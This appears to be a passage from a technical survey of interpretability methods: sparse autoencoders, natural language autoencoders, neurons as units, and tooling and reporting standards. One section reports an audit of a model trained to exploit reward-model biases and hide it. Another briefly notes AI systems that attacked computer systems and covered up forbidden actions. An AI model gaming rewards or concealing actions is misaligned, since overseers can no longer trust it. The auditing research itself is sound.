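Tests on models with hidden goals show why SAEs should be compared with simpler methods. In an earlier study that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, AI agents tried to find out why a model misbehaved. They succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents used to train the hidden goal into the model, but failed with one trained on other text. The successful SAE may have served partly as a complicated way to search those documents, in which case an ordinary search would be simpler. An auditor may also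 not know which documents to include in the SAE's training data.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a different tool for discovery that describes an activation in words instead of listing features. One copy of the language model writes a description of the activation, up to about 500 tokens long. A second, shortened copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, as in an SAE.

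The second copy learns by ordinary regression. The first needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its choice of words, and it receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. Both copies first train on Claude's summaries of text. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled descriptions even as reconstruction improved. After training on the summaries alone, the NLA explained about 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

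NLA descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

However, NLA descriptions can include false claims, such as when descriptions of a text on Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. These errors stayed about equally common throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and claims that recur over several tokens more than those that appear once. They also checked the NLA's claims against SAE features and generally found strong agreement, though the claims were often too specific for a feature to confirm. An SAE feature's label can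 also be wrong, but the feature activates according to a fixed rule that anyone can test on new text.

The researchers directly compared an NLA and an SAE on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. They had trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find this root cause of the model's behavior. The researchers trained both tools at the same layer on general text, without the invented documents.

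Agents with the NLA could identify the cause even without access to the model's training data. The SAE did not reliably improve the success rate in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

The SAE did worse than the NLA on the kind of task where it should do best, but the comparison was uneven. The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. An NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models at all. Agents that could search the original pretraining text did well without either tool, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The result also comes from one altered model, so it is weak evidence of how often an SAE would help in other audits.

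### Changes of priority

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that DeepMind's team was giving less priority to basic SAE research, partly because of the harmful-intent results. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues described the team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on safety problems where it could measure progress. They wrote that they had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how a given amount of error would affect any use of SAEs. They thought SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. They were still interested in using SAEs to look for signs of scheming.

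One reader objected that the most important scientific advances rarely have a predictable use, and that choosing projects this way may steer people away from them. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want part of the field to keep doing research without a predictable use, but they think more researchers should move toward practical work than currently do.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better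 than earlier Claude models at unwritten reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

These reasons are about urgency and would apply even if SAEs worked as well as their inventors had hoped, so the probing and steering results are better evidence about the method than any laboratory's change of plan. Neither laboratory has dropped SAEs altogether. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same year that it cut back its basic SAE research, and Anthropic published its work on turn-level SAEs a month after introducing NLAs.

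## Whether single neurons serve as well

Probes and prompts can replace an SAE on individual tasks, but a model's own MLP neurons could replace it altogether if each had a clear meaning. Neurons need no second network, introduce no reconstruction error and don't depend on an SAE's random seed. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed uninterpretable. In the one-layer model studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. In 2026, several teams argued that much of this impression came from how researchers had been interpreting neurons.

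### Two signs, strong activations and outputs

In most current models, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u measure how well the incoming activation matches two learned directions, the "gate" and the "up" direction. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If g is 4, the neuron's activation is about 7.9 when u is 2 and about −7.9 when u is −2. If g is −4, the activation is close to zero for either value of u.

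A neuron can therefore have a strong positive or a strong negative activation, and the inputs that cause each may be quite different. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, calculate that the positive pole responds best to the sum of the two directions and the negative pole to their difference. They count each pole as a separate unit. Pooling the two makes the neuron look harder to interpret than either pole is separately.

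Researchers also ignore a neuron's weak activations. Some cut-off is necessary because a neuron is almost never zero, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B influence later layers mostly through the highest 3% and lowest 3% of their activations.

The last change is to look at what a neuron writes to the residual stream. Whenever it is active, it adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". An automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention John.

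### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a circuit needs more neurons than SAE features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. On 300 pairs of sentences, they ranked units by their estimated effect on that choice. They then kept the top-ranked units, fixed all the others at their average activation, and measured on 40 new pairs

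faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb, and m_none is its value when every unit is fixed. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 0 with everything fixed and 4.5 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.9.

Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as "neurons". The MLP has already mixed its neurons together by that point, so there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be interpretable. Circuits made of the actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these coordinates. A better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness.

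Arora and colleagues also asked the chat model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Anthropic had found in another model with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

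But a small circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons. A neuron that helps with English verbs and also fires on Korean text would work just as well in a test with no Korean. The 23 neurons are also only the readable ones out of 257. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many jobs a neuron has

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire gives the boldest estimate in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

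Cammarata thinks most of the remaining untidiness in what neurons detect arises because they begin responding to related cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually fired on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this view, a neuron's training history explains the mixture of things it detects, whereas the superposition hypothesis allows a network to represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron simply because they rarely interfere.

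Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, found more systematic evidence in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and prediction loss rose by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its firings by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

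AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A judge given the description was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages where the neuron fires. When a neuron was switched off, substituting activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens.

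The simulation result is the most persuasive of these because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The judge's 95% accuracy is weaker evidence because, as with SAE features, a judge that accurate can still produce many false positives when strong firings are rare.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure is not the share of neurons that are polysemantic. The "John" neuron fires in two unrelated settings, text about passwords and text about the Bible, but passes their test because it promotes only one word. A later layer couldn't use this neuron to distinguish the two topics.

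### How much depends on the threshold

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one function with related cases or as three functions. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small and included only strong activations.

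The 92.2% figure also depends on whether the shared expert is counted. Every token in Goodfire's model passes through this expert as well as the ones the router chooses, and the researchers left it untouched. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

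The same reply repeats the test on 23 open models, again limiting the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. That is about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, while the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained on the same models have targets of 10 to 150 active features. The comparison favors the SAEs, since putting one in every layer would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%, but 4,600 active neurons per layer is still a lot to examine for one token.

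Labelling the neurons also takes work. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million of them, so a full list would need some 2.7 million descriptions, one for each pole of each neuron.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look better than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so they may seem selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested.

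Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), objects that the results hold only for the kind of text Goodfire used. It suggests testing cases such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. The objection applies equally to SAEs, and matters more for safety than for science because the behaviour people worry about is likely to appear on unusual text.

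### Neurons and features under the same tests

SAE features also look cleaner when one reads only their strongest activations. The Arabic feature described earlier, for example, is much less specific at its weakest activations. Comparing a neuron's strong activations with all of a feature's activations would therefore be unfair. Cammarata's 90% has no equivalent figure for SAE features, because no one has audited them by the same rules.

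Shabalin and Piotrowski came closest to a fair comparison, though they used transcoders instead of SAEs. They tested how well a judge could tell units apart by the texts that activate them. On the strongest activations, neurons in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features. On examples from the whole range of activations, neurons scored noticeably worse. The results give both sides some support, because neurons are readable at their strongest activations but harder to interpret at weaker ones.

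The other tests also gave mixed results. When the researchers kept only an MLP's most active neurons, the reconstructed output was less accurate than always guessing the mean. After they trained one linear map to correct the reconstruction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, though reconstruction was still worse. On the 113 probing datasets from the previous section, neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders tested.

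Transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on rare and specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether its strongest activation in web text was on that phrase. This was true for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons. Yet the neurons had averaged 0.988 out of 1 on the probing score, which is one more reason not to rely on probing alone. In a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the neurons passed the web-text check for 20.1% of phrases.

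Many transcoder features have encoder and decoder directions that both closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of most of the 13 transcoders tested, these features account for about half of all feature activations or more. They are much rarer in early layers. They fire only about a third as often as the neurons they match, so the transcoder seems to have learned only the neuron's stronger activations.

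Neuron features are much more likely than others to recur when training is repeated with another seed. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second run, compared with about 9% of the others. That would explain a good part of the disagreement between runs, at least for dictionaries trained on MLPs. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's widest transcoders, which have a million features, about half of the recurring features match no neuron, so their claim that only neuron features recur is too strong for those transcoders.

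Older evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet seems to conflict with this. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of their SAE features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3, and that 100 random features were significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons. The two results are compatible because neuron features make up a minority of the dictionary but fire very often. The Sonnet SAE also took its input from the residual stream in the middle of the model, which contains much more than the output of one MLP.

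Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE features with the base model's units on five datasets, using Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much a unit's activations differ between concepts. This distance is zero for identical distributions and largest for ones that don't overlap. SAE features separated concepts better, and partly suppressing them gave more precise control over a single concept. The score covers all of a unit's activations, including the weak ones that Goodfire sets aside, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

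In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) assume that most neurons are polysemantic, and they split each one into parts. Their program rotates a neuron's weight vector until it strongly favours a small set of words, records that direction, hides those words and repeats. They then had a language model write texts to match a description of each part, and checked whether these activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. This worked for 46% to 71% of the parts, depending on the model and layer, and for 33% to 49% of the SAE features closest to the same weights. The SAE baseline is weak, because those SAEs were trained on the residual stream and not to explain neuron weights. Still, the result gives little support to either single neurons or SAE features, since a typical neuron's weights hold several readable parts, and SAE features describe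 the neuron less well than those parts do.

Single neurons have worked fairly well in practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions, top examples and outputs, without labelled data. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

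### The residual stream has no neurons

All of this concerns MLPs. Attention outputs and the residual stream have no neurons, and many of the SAEs in public collections are trained on one of these two sites. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one could try to interpret the residual stream as a sum of earlier neurons' outputs. In a late layer, the sum would have very many terms, and it would leave out the contributions of the attention layers and the token embedding.

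The coordinates of the residual stream may be less arbitrary than researchers have assumed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the signs of single coordinates follow readable patterns for 175 concepts, and that neuron activations in the preceding layer have similar patterns. The neuron measurements are correlations, so they don't establish that those neurons write the concepts.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that both camps are right about different parts of the model. The residual stream has to carry information from every layer in limited space, which puts it under strong pressure to compress that information by letting directions overlap. Overlap among MLP neurons would add too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the savings. If this is right, researchers would read MLP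 neurons directly and keep dictionaries for the residual stream. Among other arguments, Linsefors cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer live parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. That count could be too low if the method misses rare parts, as SAEs miss rare concepts.

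## Shared conventions and missing standards

Shared software often lets researchers download a dictionary for the residual stream and load it with a few lines of code, whichever company trained it. But researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether a dictionary is any good. McDougall and colleagues open the evaluation of their Gemma 3 dictionaries by noting that "there is no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric for the quality" of an SAE or its features.

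### What the common tools fix

SAELens is an open-source Python library by Joseph Bloom and three co-authors. It downloads a dictionary, given its release name and identifier, and converts it to a standard form. Someone has to write a small loader for each team's custom file format. The converted dictionary works on activations from any model written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks.

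SAELens also trains SAEs, with separate options for each sparsity rule. Its training configuration records the model, the site, the text, the number of tokens, the learning rate and the seed, so anyone with that file could repeat most of the run. Version 6 removed many older options, partly because training practice had changed quickly.

Two teams can report the same sparsity rule but train it quite differently if their default settings differ. Version 6 widened the window for learning JumpReLU thresholds from 0.001 to 0.05 so that the thresholds respond faster during training. McDougall et al. and He et al. both used 0.001.

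A user who loads a dictionary learns little about how its makers trained it. SAELens' catalogue page *qwen3.5-27b* lists an identifier, a site and a width for each of the 128 Qwen-Scope dictionaries for one model, and the release name includes the L0. The user has to look elsewhere for the training text and the reconstruction error.

Neuronpedia provides shared access to individual features, much as SAELens does to dictionaries. According to the site, its search covers more than 50 million features and other vectors. Every feature has a fixed address made up of the model, the SAE and an index number, so different papers can refer to the same feature. As Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains, a typical page shows how often the feature fires, which output tokens it makes more likely and which passages activate it most. Many pages also include a description written by a language model, and some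 include a score for that description. Visitors can test the feature on their own text and propose a better description.

Neuronpedia's pages vary in how much they document. The page *4-llamascope-res-32k* covers a layer-4 dictionary from Llama Scope and lists the training text, context length and width. The page *3-LLAMASCOPE-RES-131K* covers a wider layer-3 dictionary from the same suite and shows only "No Configuration Found". The layer-4 page gives the architecture as JumpReLU, while He and colleagues list Llama Scope as TopK. Both may be right, because a team can train with TopK and switch to JumpReLU's fixed cut-off afterwards, but someone relying on the page alone would misreport how the dictionary was trained.

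Automated feature descriptions follow no fixed procedure. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, call many of the settings behind them "vibes-based", including the wording of the prompt and the choice of data to show the describing model. They also fed feature directions to a natural language autoencoder, which sometimes produced a description that matched the passages that most activated the feature, though they don't know why. They then used the autoencoder to build three new scores for descriptions, one of which was nearly always very low. A score on Neuronpedia therefore means little unless the method that produced it is named.

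Programs can differ even in the activations they compute for the same model. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), by Neuronpedia's founder, presents interp-engine, which gives 34 points in a model the same names in every architecture. Lin's team compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other programs, and found and helped fix errors in some of them.

SAEBench comes closest to a shared standard for quality, since it fixes the tests as well as the software. He et al. cite it as a standardised protocol, but neither they nor McDougall et al. report SAEBench scores for their own dictionaries. This is a smaller loss than it seems, because several of the tests turned out to be noisy, but it leaves the new suites without a common measure of quality.

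### What the open suites disclose

The table compares the three most recent suites.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | private, plus public chat prompts | private | public (FineWeb-Edu) |
| L0 | 10 to 150 | 50 and 100 | 80 and 160 |
| Width | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Extra seeds | for one width and L0 at selected layers | none | none |
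| Dead features | plots of firing rates | "negligible", without counts | no counts |
| Evaluation | FVU, prediction loss, automated interpretability | practical applications; no scores on the model card | variance explained, prediction loss, one steering test |
| Labels | on Neuronpedia | on Neuronpedia, for a few layers | none |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | custom | weights not yet out at publication |

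He and colleagues published a similar comparison of five suites, but some details don't match the suites' own documents. For Gemma Scope 2, it omits the million-feature dictionaries and lists a width of 128,000 that the makers don't. It also omits Qwen-Scope's 128,000-feature dictionaries and lists the authors' own suite as covering every layer, although that suite covers only nine layers of Qwen3-8B. These errors are small, but they show how hard it is to keep track of releases that are documented differently.

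Gemma Scope 2 discloses the most. It includes SAEs trained with extra seeds, so outsiders can check whether features recur across seeds without having to train SAEs themselves. Each SAE also comes with a configuration file that records its exact L0. The model card from McDougall and colleagues recommends widths of 64,000 or 256,000 and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. However, medium-L0 SAEs exist at only four layers of each model, and at every other layer users must choose between L0 targets of 10 and 100. All these values are well below the L0 of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got their best probing results on Gemma 2.

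McDougall and colleagues mention in a passage on initialisation that they used Matryoshka training, but their loss formulas contain no nested prefixes. Anyone who implemented the formulas as printed would get an ordinary JumpReLU SAE, which may be much more prone to absorption.

Outsiders know much less about the quality of the Qwen dictionaries. A model card for *Qwen-Scope* gives the size of each weight matrix and working code, but no reconstruction error or interpretability score. It also describes dictionaries trained on base models as reasonable for studying chat models in most situations, without giving numbers. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin announced Neuronpedia pages for one middle layer in each of three Qwen models, which supplied descriptions for about 1% of the suite's 272 layers.

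Licences differ as well. CC-BY-4.0 lets anyone reuse Gemma Scope 2 with attribution, even commercially. Goodfire released its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B under Meta's licence for that model. The Qwen-Scope card prohibits using interpretability tools to "interfere with model capabilities" for anything other than scientific research, and gives the project's owner the final say on what that rule means. But the Qwen Team's paper promotes the same dictionaries as tools for steering and fine-tuning models. A company that wanted to use them that way in a product would probably need legal advice.

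### Where training recipes agree and differ

Several training practices are now common across suites. Teams usually rescale the activations before training, initialize each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and use some method to limit dead features. Many also keep every decoder vector at length 1.

Length matters because a feature adds its strength times its direction to the reconstruction. A strength of 4 along a direction of length 1 adds exactly as much as a strength of 2 along a direction of length 2:

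4 × 1 = 2 × 2

Doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so an activation of 4 with a direction of length 1 is equivalent to an activation of 2 with a direction of length 2. An L1 penalty on activations alone would be 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training could lower the penalty just by making directions longer. McDougall and colleagues prevent this by resetting every direction to length 1 after each update. SAELens lets the lengths vary and multiplies each feature's penalty by the length of its direction, which gives 4 in both cases. Because these conventions scale features differently, an activation of 4 in one dictionary may correspond to an activation of 2 in another, so researchers can't compare raw activations between them.

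Papers also rescale activations differently. McDougall and colleagues scale them to an average squared length of 1. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a small 2026 release, scales them to an average length of √d, where d is the number of entries in an activation. With d = 5,120, the same relative error gives a squared error roughly 5,120 times as large, so raw losses and values of λ are not comparable between the two, although rescaling does not affect FVU.

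Teams read the same papers, so their agreement on a practice is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The code-domain suite uses the same auxiliary loss settings as OpenAI's 2024 SAEs, and *Qwen-Scope* cites OpenAI for its auxiliary loss weight of 1/32. None of these teams seems to have tested whether 1/32 is the best weight for its own model. Similarly, He et al. say they chose JumpReLU because of its results in Gemma Scope.

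The suites differ on larger choices. The two Gemma suites and Qwen3-Instruct SAE use JumpReLU, while Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream. Batch sizes range from 4,096 tokens for Gemma Scope 2 to 20,480 for Qwen3-Instruct SAE.

The training text may have the largest effect on which features an SAE's dictionary contains. Each SAE in the code-domain suite was trained on 50 million tokens of code and then on 60 million more. The earlier versions reportedly reconstruct the model's written reasoning better, so the additional training on code apparently made the dictionaries worse on another kind of text.

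### Why scores from different suites rarely compare

Two of the suites cover the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B, but they differ in the version of the model (base or chat), the training text, the sparsity rule, the width and the L0. If one suite had cleaner features, comparing the two would not show which of the five differences was responsible.

The lack of standards is harder to notice when papers use the same name for different metrics. McDougall et al. define "delta LM loss" as the increase in the model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace activations, so lower is better. Higher is better in He et al., who use the name for how fully the model recovers its original performance.

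"Attention output" also has two meanings. McDougall and colleagues record it before the attention layer's final linear transformation, while He and colleagues record it after. This difference may explain part of their disagreement over which site is hardest to reconstruct.

Steering tests are also hard to compare because they use different measures. Goodfire had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate responses from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance to the task. He et al. identified refusals by searching responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry". By that measure, amplifying one feature in Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95% on one test set, and refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. Both increases count as successes because the aim was to make the model refuse everything. A developer who wanted a safer chatbot would see the second as a serious failure.

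Running both dictionaries on the same text with the same code would remove some of these differences, but not those set during training, such as width and L0. Controlling for those requires training SAEs that differ in one setting at a time, as SAEBench did on two fairly small models.

### What researchers say is missing

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. SAELens mainly serves the first step and Neuronpedia the second. Methods for the third are the least settled, although that step would reveal mistakes in the other two. For this step, the review discusses benchmarks and model organisms, which are models that researchers build so that they already know part of the answer.

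Sharkey and colleagues also write that current methods for breaking a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. This makes it hard to write a quality standard, because it would have to specify what a good dictionary recovers. A reporting standard could come sooner, because researchers can agree to publish the number of live features without agreeing on how many there should be.

Standards bodies and governments could also set requirements. McDougall et al. and He et al. justify their methods by citing earlier research, and neither mentions a formal standard, government guidance or a law. This is weak evidence that none exists, since researchers have little reason to cite a regulation when choosing a sparsity penalty. Sharkey et al. list translating technical progress into tools for AI policy as one of the field's open problems.

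### A reporting checklist

Each item in the following checklist is inferred from the finding it names, and the checklist is not an agreed standard. Most items need only numbers that a team already has. Extra seeds and random baselines need more training, but a team can limit the added compute by running them at a single width and L0, as McDougall and colleagues did with their seeds.

- The exact point in the model where the activations come from, because two teams use "attention output" for different vectors.
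- The training text, the number of distinct tokens and any filter on extreme activations, because Koriagin and colleagues found that wider dictionaries need more distinct data.
- The measured L0, with results for at least one higher value, because an L0 that is too low mixes concepts that tend to occur together.
- The number of live features and the size of the sample used to count them, because most features in Anthropic's widest dictionary never fired in the sample.
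- The rise in prediction loss, and the variance explained both with and without any outlier direction, because an outlier direction can hide large errors in the rest of the activation.
- The share of features that recur with another seed, because Paulo and Belrose found that two runs can share fewer than a third of their features.
- The noise in each benchmark score and the score of an SAE with a frozen random part, because such SAEs came within a few hundredths of trained ones on some tests.
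- The model and prompt behind each set of labels, and how often the labels predict correctly at real firing rates, because even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when a feature is rare.
- For any practical use, the result of a simpler method on the same data, because linear probes beat SAE features at detecting harmful intent.
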